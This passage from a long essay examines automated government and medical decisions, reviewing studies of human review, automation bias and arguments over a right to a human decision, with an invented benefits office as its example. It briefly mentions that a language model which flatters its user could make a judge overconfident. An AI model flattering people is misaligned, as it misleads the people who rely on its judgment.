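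Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, applied this method to 1,891 arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. In each case, a judge chose between releasing the person on a signature and requiring cash bail. In a random half of the cases, the judge also saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring formula based on age and criminal history. Seeing the recommendation did not significantly change the judge's error rate. The formula alone tended to do worse than the judge, mainly because it was harsher. In the cases the judge decided without the recommendation, following the formula would have meant cash bail for about 36% of people, compared with about 25% under the judge. Replacing the judge with a language model also led to worse decisions.

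How people, machines and the two together rank depends partly on how much weight each type of error gets. When the aim was to predict missed court dates, Ben-Michael and colleagues could clearly prefer the judge only if unnecessary cash bail counted at least 1.63 times as much as a mistaken release. Their analysis used interim data from the trial.

This is consistent with the New York result, because Kleinberg's group trained a model on a large set of local cases, while the Wisconsin tool is a simple formula. Evidence about one tool therefore has little bearing on another, even when both support the same kind of decision. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the wider research and concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

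A benefits agency can often avoid the selective labels problem. A careful official can usually establish later whether an applicant qualified, so the invented office could re-examine a random sample of its refusals. A lender would have to lend to a random sample of the people it normally refuses to check its own refusals, and few lenders would want to.

### What happens when a person reviews the machine

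Michelle Vaccaro, Thomas Malone and a colleague pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people, AI and combinations of the two. MIT Sloan, the business school where Malone works, reports that the combinations did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, despite a quoted expectation that they would do "quite a bit better". *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives the differences in standard deviations, which allow comparison between different tasks. Combinations beat people alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better, the person or the AI. Combining the two produced a gain of 0.46 when people were better than the AI and a loss of 0.54 when the AI was better.

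The experiments ranged from classifying images to writing code, and they predate current models, so the averages may not hold for any particular agency. But the more accurate a system is, the more right decisions reviewers can mistakenly reverse, so review can make an accurate system worse. The invented office's software gets 96,100 of its 100,000 decisions right and 3,900 wrong. Suppose staff review them all, reverse half of the wrong decisions and mistakenly reverse 3% of the right ones. They correct 1,950 errors and introduce 2,883 new ones. To break even, they could mistakenly reverse only about 2% of the right decisions.

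Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, compared physicians, AI models and physicians using AI. They built 100 cases from real requests for specialist advice, and specialists rated thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm. Then 101 American generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases, two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they chose. The physicians scored higher with access to AI, but still below leading models working alone.

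The doctors had often left out good suggestions that the AI had made. If they had added every recommendation from GPT-5.4 to their own plans, they would have beaten both the model and themselves. So the doctors did know things the model had missed, but they didn't combine the two well. The study scored written plans against a checklist, with another AI doing most of the marking, and it didn't follow any patients. It also gives no reason to trust the models blindly. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained advice that could cause severe harm, usually because something important was missing. (Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37%.)

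Other medical experiments also find that AI helps doctors. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors reached a correct diagnosis in 65% of simulated consultations without AI and 75% with it. That is a good reason to give doctors AI, but researchers must also test the AI alone to learn whether a doctor improves on its accuracy. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that did this. Doctors in the trial used AI for either a first or a second opinion. Both approaches improved diagnosis over conventional resources, but neither was clearly better than AI alone.

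Human review can make decisions much less accurate when the machine is much better at the task than the reviewers. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports a lie-detection experiment in which people who saw predictions from a model that was right 90% of the time were right only 76% of the time, less often than if they had copied the model.

The averages also hide differences between reviewers. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that about 90% of the judges they studied did worse than a bail algorithm when they overrode its recommendations, and most of those did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they used relevant information it lacked and reacted less to striking but uninformative details.

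### Automation bias

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to follow a machine's bad advice or to overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. For example, a benefits official might approve a mistaken refusal, or fail to notice that the software never read the second page of a doctor's letter.

Evidence that looks convincing can make people more likely to accept a machine's wrong answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly unaided and 82.6% with a language model. The model's answers came with sources, and the physicians judged whether each source supported the answer. When they saw support, they replaced their own wrong answer with the model's correct one 77% of the time, compared with 34% when they didn't. But they also resisted the model's wrong answers only 35% of the time,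 compared with 92%. Part of this may reflect which questions had plausible sources. Even so, an official reading an AI agent's fluent, well-referenced assessment could easily react the same way.

Explanations don't reliably help either. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, even when the clinicians were shown a visual explanation of the AI's output.

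Reviewers may also fail to correct discrimination. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The participants were about as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. The decisions were experimental, so participants had less at stake than real employers, but the result casts doubt on the idea that a reviewer will notice unfair advice. Someone who sees one application at a time may have no way to detect that a system treats women worse on average.

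Yet reviewers also reject good advice, as the doctors in the study by Wu and colleagues did. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes research in which radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own judgment. They also treated its predictions as independent evidence, although both judgments were based on the same image. Training reviewers simply to be more sceptical or more trusting would fix one error and worsen the other, so they need to tell the machine's good answers from its bad ones.

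### Oversight rules can protect bad tools

Many laws and policies nevertheless rely on human oversight as a safeguard. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people mostly cannot do the oversight the policies require. He also argues that because the policies promise protection anyway, they make it easier for governments to adopt faulty tools and to blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. Green proposes that agencies first show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision, then produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before using the tool.

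*Humanwashing* (2026) makes a similar complaint about marketing labels such as "human in the loop". The term, modelled on "greenwashing", refers to using such labels to make a system look safer without disclosing its weaknesses. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, argues that an organisation with enough staff to review every decision properly wouldn't need the software, because the staff could make the decisions themselves. That goes a little too far, since checking a decision can be quicker than making it, and staff don't have to check them all. But the concern is fair when an agency has promised both large savings and careful review.

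A stricter argument is that supervision can't make up for a tool that is unfit for its task. If a tool predicts better than people do and spreads its errors fairly, a reviewer who overrides it will usually make matters worse. If it predicts worse than people do, the organisation shouldn't use it, and a reviewer can't correct it case by case without knowing which predictions are wrong. Either way, protection has to come from testing the tool before anyone uses it.

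In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court rejected a challenge from Eric Loomis, who objected that a judge had sentenced him with the help of COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. As Solove and Matsumi recount, the court reasoned that the score merely gave the judge "more complete information". But more information helps only if it is good and the judge knows how much weight to give it. Some COMPAS assessments also use facts that a defendant can't choose, such as family background. If it is wrong to lengthen someone's sentence because of their parents, the judge should ignore a score based on that, not just give it less weight.

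The argument against relying on supervision is persuasive for tools that perform badly in all kinds of cases. It is weaker for a tool that is better than people overall but worse in cases that a reviewer can recognise, because the reviewer could improve the results by deciding only those cases.

### When review earns its cost

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested a fact-checking task in which the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. The researchers gave people the cases where the AI rated its own confidence as low. On those cases, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using people's answers there and the AI's everywhere else was more accurate than using either alone.

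The gains may be small in other settings. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tried a similar method on a wider range of problems and improved accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. People were right where the AI was wrong on just 8.9% of items, which is the most that any way of dividing the work could gain. A reviewer who has the same information as the machine and makes the same mistakes adds very little accuracy.

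Review is therefore most useful when the reviewer knows something the system does not. A doctor may have seen last week's blood test, or a benefits official may be able to phone an employer and learn that a missing payslip was never issued. The advantage is a practical one and can disappear if the organisation gives the software the same records. (People might still have a moral claim to a human decision, whatever the accuracy.)

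It also helps if reviewers form their own view before they see the machine's. According to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), statistically combining independent human and AI judgments often beats using either alone. But forming an independent view takes longer than checking a finished recommendation, and an organisation that automated to save time may not want to spend the extra time.

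An organisation can limit the drawbacks of review by checking only the decisions where mistakes are common or serious. The invented office's software refuses 30,300 people, 2,100 of them wrongly. Suppose the reviewers from the earlier example look only at these refusals, and still reverse half of the wrong decisions and 3% of the right ones. They prevent 1,050 wrongful refusals and cause 846 wrongful grants. This reduces the number of errors by 204, whereas reviewing every decision increased it. Using the office's weights, and leaving aside any delay, the total harm falls from 45,600 points to about 26,300.

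That result depends on reviewers having enough time to find half the mistakes. At 20 minutes a file, reviewing the 30,300 refusals would take 10,100 hours a year, which is full-time work for about six officials. One official working alone would have just over three minutes per file, which is hardly enough time to read it, let alone phone an employer.

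## Whether people are owed a decision by a human

Suppose a benefits office uses software that refuses a woman because she earns too much to qualify. A careful official would also have refused her, but she objects that nobody looked at her case. If her objection is sound, some people are owed a human decision however accurate the software is. Otherwise, the choice between staff and software depends only on results, such as accuracy, speed and which people bear the errors.

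Many governments accept some form of her objection. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among those that have endorsed a right to have a person decide or review important cases. Some people go further and call it an emerging human right, according to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *From digital rights to international human rights*, though others disagree.

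### Three different rights

The phrase "right to a human decision" covers three proposals. With a right to appeal, the software decides first and a human reconsiders the case if the client asks. With a right to opt out, the client can have a human decide from the start. The third proposal, exclusion, bars machines from making certain decisions even when the client would prefer a machine. An example would be a rule that only a human may judge a criminal trial. Farooqui (2026) argues for a similar right in *A Procedural Right to a Human Judge*.

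Writers often treat these proposals as one. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) argues that people should keep "final say or review" in areas such as credit, healthcare, employment and criminal justice. Final say could mean that an official decides every case, while review could mean that an official looks only at the few that clients challenge. *Data Justice in Practice* (2022), a guide for developers, is more careful and lists separate rights to have a person review a decision, to avoid solely automated decisions, and to choose contact with a human being. Other legitimate grounds can override the right to human contact.

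At the invented office, with appeals, every applicant would get an immediate answer and staff would reopen only the cases that applicants challenge. With an opt-out, applicants who choose a decision by staff would wait a month. With exclusion, everyone would wait a month, and the rate of wrongful refusal would rise from about 1% to 4% among the 65,000 eligible people with regular incomes.

Exclusion therefore needs the strongest justification, since it denies automated decisions to people who would have chosen them. Clients' entitlements don't easily justify it, because people can usually give those up. Yet lawmakers tend to insist more firmly on a human as the stakes rise. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds this puzzling, given the evidence that automation works in high-stakes fields such as healthcare and transport. Part of the reason may be that high stakes strengthen both sides,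 because accuracy and the way the decision maker treats people both matter more when people have more to lose.

### Dignity and the weight of a decision

The philosopher Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that even a correct machine decision can wrong someone. Her argument starts from "recognition respect", Stephen Darwall's term for the respect that people are entitled to simply because they are human moral agents. It has three premises:

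1. Decisions that cut to the core of a person's life, such as a life sentence or a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment, call for recognition respect.
2. Showing that respect requires someone to "bear the moral weight", which means endorsing the decision for this particular person while appreciating what it will do to their life.
3. Software can't bear that weight, because it has no self-consciousness and doesn't share human vulnerability.

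It follows that a fully automated decision denies people something they are entitled to, even if every expert agrees with the outcome. Having an official read out the result doesn't change this, because the official hasn't personally judged the case.

People who think AI systems could become conscious will doubt the third premise. But Susienka also argues that even a conscious system would lack the obligations humans have to one another.

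The law professor Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), challenges the assumption that human decision makers show people more respect than machines do. In a busy welfare office or criminal court, a powerful stranger may go through someone's failings in public, rank them in a few minutes and perhaps take a dislike to them, while a machine would not show them contempt. Huq mentions that users of Woebot, an automated therapist, found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged, and suggests that welfare recipients might feel similar relief.

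This reply shows that a human decision doesn't guarantee dignity, but a human decision could still be necessary for it. Susienka could say that the hurried official has failed to bear the moral weight too. But then people are entitled to an attentive human decision, which costs far more than a human signature. An agency that gives its officials six minutes a file can't provide one for everybody. It would have to spend much more or save that attention for the gravest cases. Susienka claims the right only for some high-stakes cases and wants public debate to settle which ones. (She cites Huq as an advocate of the right, although his article argues against it.)

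### Duties within relationships

Susienka thinks the case for a human decision is stronger when the decision maker already has a relationship with the person. A doctor has duties of care to a particular patient, and a judge owes the defendant justice and respect. If one of those duties is to make the decision and take responsibility for it, a doctor who just relays a machine's decision has failed in that duty, even if the decision is right.

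The best reply is probably that a doctor's duties exist for the patient's sake. If software reads a scan more reliably, a doctor who ignores it to preserve the relationship has misunderstood the relationship's purpose. Doctors already rely on laboratory tests and on specialists the patient never meets. A doctor can accept the software's result, explain it to the patient and discuss what happens next. So the argument gives doctors a strong reason to remain involved but a weaker one to make every decision themselves.

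Susienka doubts that this compromise would last, because people under pressure to conform would rarely override the machine. She quotes a report in which Karen Yeung warns that such people can become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for systems they only partly control. The worry is reasonable, but applies much more to an official signing off hundreds of refusals than to a doctor who knows the patient.

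The argument is weak where there is no existing relationship. An online lender has never met its applicants, and an application to the invented office goes to whichever official is free.

Another argument concerns how automation affects the people who would otherwise make the decisions. Susienka draws on the philosopher John Dewey's view that citizens lose their sense of responsibility for their society when they feel shut out of its decisions. An official who has to apply a harsh law to one person after another may begin to ask whether the law is right. If software applies it, nobody has to face that question. This argument could support excluding machines altogether, because the benefit belongs to society and a client can't waive it. But it is a poor basis for an individual right. Huq argues that a society can build in ways to question and revise its laws without having a person decide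 each case.

### Being judged on one's own case

Another common complaint is that automated decisions fail to treat people as individuals. On this view, the state should treat people according to their own conduct and merits, but a predictive system bases its decisions on what similar people have done. Susienka objects to being judged by her zip code or her parents' actions, and asks for "a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me".

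Huq replies that people generalise too, since an official's experience consists largely of other people's cases. He also says that software can use evidence about the individual, such as their bank statements, when an agency supplies it. He adds that governments rely on population-wide evidence when they require seatbelts or vaccinations, and that few people think this insults anyone's individuality.

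He thinks a narrower version of the complaint is more plausible. Imagine a laptop whose screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. A friend walks past and sees that the screen is blue. The owner, who is out, also believes it is blue, but only because it usually is. Unlike the owner's belief, the friend's depends on the colour of the screen at that moment. If the screen turns out to have been another colour, her mistake calls for an explanation, perhaps poor eyesight, while the owner's can be put down to chance.

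The same difference matters when an authority holds someone responsible for a past act. Eric Loomis, the Wisconsin defendant who challenged the use of COMPAS, denied taking part in a drive-by shooting and said he had joined the gunman in the car only afterwards. Rubel and colleagues describe how COMPAS used information such as his prior arrests, employment and criminal associates, and rated him a high risk for future offences. That might help a court predict what he would do next, but it could not show whether he was in the car during the shooting.

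Huq treats this mainly as a problem of deterrence. If an authority punishes people on the basis of statistics about others, behaving well doesn't protect them, so the punishment gives them no reason to behave well. He concludes that the individual has no complaint, because deterrence is the state's interest. But the individual does seem to have a complaint. If the invented office stopped a woman's payments for fraud because people with similar bank records often cheat, she could object that being honest had not helped her. She could make the same objection to an official who relied on the same statistic. She is entitled to a decision based on evidence about what she did, whether a person or a machine makes it.

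### Reasons and mercy

On one view, anyone who makes a serious decision about another person should give reasons for it, and those reasons count as an answer only if someone takes responsibility for them and can be questioned or criticized. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) describes how giving reasons, when people do it, respects both the decision maker and the person affected. It also puts the decision maker under pressure to decide well, both from colleagues and reviewers and from concern for their own reputation, which software does not have.

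Huq replies that public authorities often act without giving reasons. Police officers stop people in the street, and the US Supreme Court declines to hear cases, usually without explanation. He adds that an automated system has reasons behind it, which its designers supplied when they chose its goal, data and rules. Those reasons may satisfy a taxpayer who asks why the office refuses people above a certain income, but they won't satisfy a client who asks why the software misread her payslip, because the designers never saw it. An official could satisfy her by looking into the matter afterwards and taking responsibility for the answer, so this argument supports a right to appeal more than the other two rights.

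The law professor Courtney Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, doubts that the demand for explanations is a reason to prefer human decision-makers. People who demand an explanation usually want the reasons that actually produced the decision, and Cox argues that even a conscientious judge can't always give them. A judge might think two legal theories are equally likely to be correct, when the plaintiff obviously wins under one and the defendant under the other. If nothing else favours either theory, the judge might reasonably toss a coin. But the written judgment can't say so, because under both theories a coin toss is no ground for deciding the case. The judge therefore gives one theory's reasons, even though the coin toss settled the case.

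If good judges sometimes do this, a mismatch between software's stated and actual reasons is a weaker argument for preferring judges. But a judge can still face an appeal or public criticism for a bad ruling, so Cox's example is a weaker objection to the demand for someone who can answer for the decision.

Another argument for human decisions is that a person can show mercy. A rule may be right for almost everyone and still be cruel to a widow who missed an appointment because of her husband's funeral. An official with discretion can make an exception for her, while software that only applies the rule can't. Huq replies that nobody is entitled to mercy, by definition, so it can't be the basis of a right. But a right to ask for mercy is different from a right to receive it. Prisoners, for example, have no right to a pardon, but they can petition someone with the power to grant one.

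Even so, this doesn't require a human to make the first decision, since an official can show mercy after an automated refusal. Mercy can also be unfair. The federal judges in Posner and Saran's comparison tended to favour the more sympathetic defendant, and applicants who write moving letters are not always those most in need.

### Huq's case for a well-calibrated machine

Huq argues that nothing justifies a general right to a human decision. He limits this argument to state decisions that software can plausibly make, where there are many similar cases and enough past data to learn from. These include welfare, bail and sentencing predictions, but exclude many questions that courts settle at trial.

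He first argues that a right to some human involvement would be worthless, because people choose the goal, data and design of every system, so every machine decision already satisfies it. A meaningful right would have to require a person to use judgment after the software has dealt with the individual. Its defenders must then explain why human judgment matters so much more at that point than earlier.

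Huq examines four possible explanations for why people might be owed a human decision. He rejects accuracy because machines often make fewer errors than people on tasks that both can do. He also rejects arguments from the interests of the person affected, including dignity and mercy, and arguments from the character of the decision, such as its reasons and its use of group data. The fourth explanation is that human decisions benefit society as a whole, for example by slowing the state down when it might otherwise use its powers too freely and by stopping large organisations from gaining too much control over people. Huq shares some of these concerns but doubts that scattered individuals could do much about them by asking for a human decision. He points to online privacy, where individual rights have done little to curb powerful companies.

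One persuasive argument for human review is that people have information about their own lives that an automated system lacks, and a human reviewer can listen to them. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was found only when one conscientious person looked into it.

Huq objects to building a right on her case, partly because reviewers introduce errors as well as correcting them. After the Supreme Court gave federal judges more discretion over sentencing in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply, nearly doubling in some places, and some studies found larger racial disparities. Limiting review to people whom the machine has refused doesn't solve this, because those who appeal may be the better-off or better-informed rather than those with good cases. A reviewer can't easily tell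 people like Catherine from the undeserving ones, whom Huq calls "Elizabeth Taylors".

He also argues that new information is often irrelevant. Many laws list the facts that count, so an applicant who brings up something else can't change the result. When the system lacks an important fact, he would rather improve the system for everyone than correct one case at a time.

The objection that review adds more errors than it removes depends on the reviewers and the cases. In the invented office, reviewing only refusals reduced the total harm. The point about fixed lists of facts doesn't answer Taylor's complaint, because the system had one of the listed facts wrong and she didn't need to introduce a new kind. Improving the system for everyone is worthwhile, but she needed housing in the meantime.

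Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, enforceable in court, instead of a right to a human decision. In statistics, a score is well calibrated if, for instance, about 90% of the people it rates as 90% likely to repay a loan do repay it. Huq uses the term more broadly to mean that the system should not rely on flawed training data, should meet the industry's usual performance standards, and should respect due process, privacy and equality. Experts could inspect its code and test how it behaves in use. He offers this idea tentatively and leaves much of the detail open.

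Such a right would help the seasonal workers at the invented office, since software that wrongly refuses 28% of one group could hardly pass a test of equality. But suppose the office wrongly refused only 1% of eligible people in every group. It would still deny money to 700 eligible people a year, even though each had received a well-calibrated machine decision. Huq accepts this kind of result and compares it to criminal trials, where the standard of reasonable doubt allows some wrongful convictions. But courts also hear appeals from people who say they were wrongly convicted. His argument works well against a rule that a person must decide every case, but much less well against a right to have a person correct a mistake.

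In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) likewise concludes that the right has failed to secure either accuracy or dignity, and proposes replacing it with other ways to foster human agency. Cary Coglianese calls Huq's proposal a right to a better decision in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), and expects that people may one day demand a right to have a machine decide.

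### When nobody knows which decision is better

Cox objects that a right to a better decision helps little when people don't know what "better" means. A decision maker can know every fact of a case and still be unsure what they ought to do, which philosophers call normative uncertainty. It differs from disagreement, because somebody deciding alone can have it. It also differs from the technical problem of getting a machine to do what its designers want, because the designers may not know what they should want.

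The designers of most automated systems must settle such questions beforehand by choosing a rule or goal that the software applies to every case. Cox argues that simply picking the moral or legal view most likely to be right is a mistake, because it ignores how bad it would be if that view were wrong.

Suppose a woman who receives a benefit from the invented office missed a compulsory interview to sit with a dying friend. The rules excuse absences for a family emergency. The office knows all the facts but is unsure whether such a close friend should count as family. It thinks there is a 90% chance that the strict view is right and the friend should not count, and a 10% chance that the lenient view is right and the friend should.

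| | Strict view is right (90%) | Lenient view is right (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the payment | No harm | Wrongful refusal: 20 |
| Keep paying | Wrongful grant: 2 | No harm |

If the loss of a payment is weighted like a refusal, then by the office's own weights stopping the payment has an expected harm of 2 (10% of 20), and continuing it has an expected harm of 1.8 (90% of 2). The office should therefore keep paying, even though it thinks she probably doesn't qualify. Software that followed only the strict view would stop the payment.

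A second mistake can occur even without these weights. If the more likely view allows either of two decisions and the less likely view allows only one of them, the decision that both views allow is plainly safer. Software that follows only the more likely view might select the other decision.

The office could avoid both mistakes by telling the software to keep paying in such cases. Cox warns that no general formula exists for this, because seriousness may not be comparable across rival moral theories. Designers also can allow only for doubts they already have, and a new case may raise an unforeseen one, as when a rule that seemed obvious turns out to treat a particular person terribly. This strengthens the argument for individual treatment, since taking someone's case seriously can mean letting it change one's mind about the rule.

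Cox would therefore ask how much a decision maker should settle at once, which she calls the "scope of choice". Planning a week's meals has a broad scope, and ordering each dish at the table has a narrow one. A broad scope is sensible for driving, because someone who has decided in advance not to swerve for squirrels is safer than someone who decides at speed, even if the rule fails when the animal is a kangaroo. Courts exist partly to confront hard cases, so they may need a narrower scope. Cox offers no method for choosing the scope and says the problem is very difficult.

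The argument is persuasive for decisions that depend on words such as "reasonable" or "family". It is weaker for most of the invented office's work, which is checking whether an income is below a limit. It also does not always favour a human decision-maker, because an official who must follow a manual is no freer than software to reopen a moral question.

### Systems that can reason about a new case

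Part of the objection seems not to apply to a language-model agent. It can read the letter about the dying friend, set out the arguments on both sides and conclude that the answer is unclear, even if no one has written a rule about friends. This ability also weakens one of the limits Huq proposed in 2020. He wrote that machines should not make decisions with a moral element, and saw no reason to think they could do so effectively in the foreseeable future. Cox says more recent language models have something like the moral reasoning of a philosophy undergraduate, and notes that a limit based on what machines can't do may disappear as they improve.

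Cox accepts that some systems might be suitable even for court cases if they can leave questions open. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describe machines designed to serve human goals without being certain what those goals are. Such a machine acts cautiously and asks questions. But if it asks a person and waits for the answer, that person has taken part in the decision. Cox's exception therefore applies more clearly to systems that work with people than to systems that decide alone.

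An agent that decided the friend's case by itself would need a separate defence. Its designers would not have settled the answer in advance, because it could weigh the arguments afresh each time. But the same model would decide every similar case, and its training may incline it towards the same view in all of them. A hundred officials would probably disagree about the friend, which would alert the office to a question it had not settled. If the office used a hundred copies of one model instead, they might all agree, and it could mistake their agreement for a sign that the answer was obvious.

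An office could partly test how much this matters by giving an AI agent cases on which thoughtful officials disagree, and checking whether it flags them as difficult or gives a confident answer. If it reliably referred hard cases to officials, Cox's argument would give little reason to stop it from deciding the rest. Susienka's argument would be unaffected, because she objects to the absence of a moral agent however well the machine reasons.

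Judges can also use such systems in a less drastic way. In a 2025 case, a judge on the District of Columbia Court of Appeals used ChatGPT to test his intuitions about what counts as common knowledge. Cox suggests that judges could similarly use language models on moral questions, to look for objections and conflicts between their principles, although a model that flatters its user could make a judge overconfident.

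### What people think of machine decisions

Some people object to machine decisions in principle, and greater accuracy would not remove that objection. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), Reuben Binns and colleagues studied how people perceive justice in algorithmic decisions. Huq quotes their finding that "the very idea" of a system making an important decision from past data seemed unfair to some people.

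In surveys by Dong and colleagues, benefit claimants were somewhat less willing than non-claimants to let AI decide. But the question was only about willingness, so the answers don't show whether claimants worried about dignity, distrusted the agency or expected more mistakes than the survey described.

Other evidence is less direct. In a 2018 survey by the consulting firm Accenture, most patients preferred seeing a doctor in person to virtual care, but virtual care can include a video call with a doctor, so the result is weak evidence of how patients feel about machines. That same year, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a very effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and went back to human judgment, which found far fewer. Huq presents this as a sign of public unease. It also shows that people may accept much worse results to have a human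 decide.

eBay's automated tool for settling disputes between buyers and sellers is an example on the other side. According to The Regulatory Review, it apparently works so well that customers who have used it are more likely to return than those who never had a dispute. But customers who get into disputes may already use eBay more, and losing a dispute over a purchase is much less serious than losing a benefit.

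Research on human officials suggests that being heard matters in itself. Tom Tyler and others have found that people are more willing to obey the law after an official gives them a chance to speak, although more recent work has challenged the evidence. The same may not hold for software that invites a written statement. Huq suspects that the wish for a human listener may fade, and that what now seems insensitive will seem ordinary to the next generation.

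These attitudes matter morally in at least two ways. Feeling humiliated is a harm, so an agency that weighs benefits against harms should count it. Respect also depends partly on shared customs, so if most people in a society take an automated eviction notice as an insult, a landlord who sends one can't easily deny that it expresses disrespect.

But a survey can't settle what people are entitled to. Someone may feel well treated by a friendly official who is biased against them, or badly treated by a system that decided correctly on good evidence. An applicant at the invented office might be content with a quick refusal because she doesn't know that the software wrongly refuses 28% of people like her. The philosophical arguments don't depend on what most people think either. If Susienka is right, a patient who doesn't mind a machine's decision has still gone without recognition.

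People's preferences differ, so they support an opt-out better than exclusion, because an opt-out lets those who want a person have one without making the others wait. But the choice is real only for people who can get by during the wait. A seasonal worker who chose staff at the invented office would cut the risk of a wrongful refusal from 28% to 4%, but would have to live for a month without the money. Those with no savings might have to take the software's decision, even if they would gain most from a human one.

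## Turning the values of clients, staff and the public into design requirements

Before building the software, the designers at the invented benefits office could have found out how seasonal workers earn their money. That might have spared those workers the choice between a fast decision and an accurate one. Value-sensitive design is a method for learning such things early and turning them into requirements. Batya Friedman and her colleagues at the University of Washington developed it for computer systems in general, and other researchers have adapted it to AI. Friedman defines a value as anything that a person or group considers important in life, such as privacy or peace of mind.

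*Designing for human rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020) describes the three kinds of investigation that the method combines. In a conceptual investigation, designers work out whom the system affects, which values are at stake and what those values mean in that setting. In an empirical investigation, they use interviews, surveys and observation to learn what those people need and care about. In a technical investigation, they build and test ways to support the values.

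At the invented office, designers might begin by asking whether fairness requires similar error rates for every group. Interviews might then show that many applicants have payslips from three or four employers, and a test might show that the software counts only the first payslip. The investigations can happen in any order and usually overlap, because a prototype may reveal a conflict between values that nobody had noticed before it was built.

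### People who never touch the system

Value-sensitive design divides the people a system affects into direct stakeholders, who use it, and indirect stakeholders, who are affected without using it. In a system with human review, the official who reads the software's recommendation is a direct stakeholder. Designers tend to hear about flaws from these officials, because people who work with a bad tool every day complain about it.

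Without a reviewer, the software may have hardly any users. The French households whose energy vouchers never came had not used the software that failed to match their records, and the Australian job seekers did not operate the system that cancelled their payments. Someone who applies online is a direct stakeholder in a limited sense, since she fills in the form but doesn't see what happens to it afterwards. Her children and her landlord are indirect stakeholders who never see the form. Indirect stakeholders therefore carry most of the risk in a fully automated system, and designers will learn little about that risk if they test the system only with its users.

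Designers have to seek out clients, staff and members of the public. Aizenberg and van den Hoven recommend value scenarios, which are detailed imagined stories about the technology in use, written to bring out misuse and long-term effects. They also advise designers to notice when some participants fall silent, since others may have pushed them aside.

Researchers disagree about whether to start from a fixed list of values. Friedman and her colleagues proposed thirteen, including human welfare, privacy, freedom from bias, autonomy, accountability and courtesy. Critics would rather ask stakeholders what matters to them. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, see weaknesses in both approaches. A list can omit something important in a particular setting, while stakeholders may fail to put an important value into words, or designers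 may not have found the right stakeholders. They suggest using a list to guard against omissions and adding the values stakeholders raise. They also note that some of what stakeholders want has no ethical weight, so designers can't simply build in whatever they ask for.

### Four phases for AI

Umbrello and van de Poel think AI needs a modified version of the method, and they explain why with an imaginary tax office that wants unbiased software to pick out tax returns that deserve a closer look. The designers leave out ethnicity, then leave out postcodes too when they realise that these can stand in for ethnicity. But the software may still learn a bias from past officials' judgments or from an unrepresentative set of cases. It may even behave as if it followed a biased rule that nobody wrote and nobody can find by inspecting the software. A design that meets a value at first may therefore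 fail to meet it later.

Their process has four phases, and designers may go through them several times.

In the first phase, designers study the context, including what the existing human process does besides producing decisions. Aizenberg and van den Hoven give the example of a university that wants software to recommend courses to students. Besides matching courses to grades, a human adviser may draw out interests that a student was too timid to mention, or support an anxious student. Similarly, an official who takes an application for one benefit may tell the applicant about another. If the designers of the invented office's software didn't know this happened, they would remove this help without meaning to.

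The second phase is to identify values from three sources. Some are social goals that the system should promote, such as good health, and Umbrello and van de Poel take these from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. Some are values that any AI system should respect: human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The rest come from the setting and the people in it.

In the third phase, designers turn the values into requirements. Values to promote become criteria, which the system should meet as fully as possible, while values to respect become constraints, which it must meet to be acceptable. This distinction is close to the one between beneficence and non-maleficence. It guards against systems that break no rules but help nobody, and against owners who use a worthy goal to excuse the harm their systems do.

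The fourth phase is prototyping, which Umbrello and van de Poel extend over the system's whole life. They compare it to testing a new drug, first in small trials and then in larger ones. Some effects depend on how people behave, so designers can't predict them from the software alone. For example, Dutch scientists warned in 2020 that a COVID-19 contact-tracing app might give people a false sense of security and make them less careful about keeping their distance, a risk that privacy engineering would not have revealed. Once a system is in general use, its owner has to keep watching for such effects and redesign the system when they appear.

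### From a value to something an office can test

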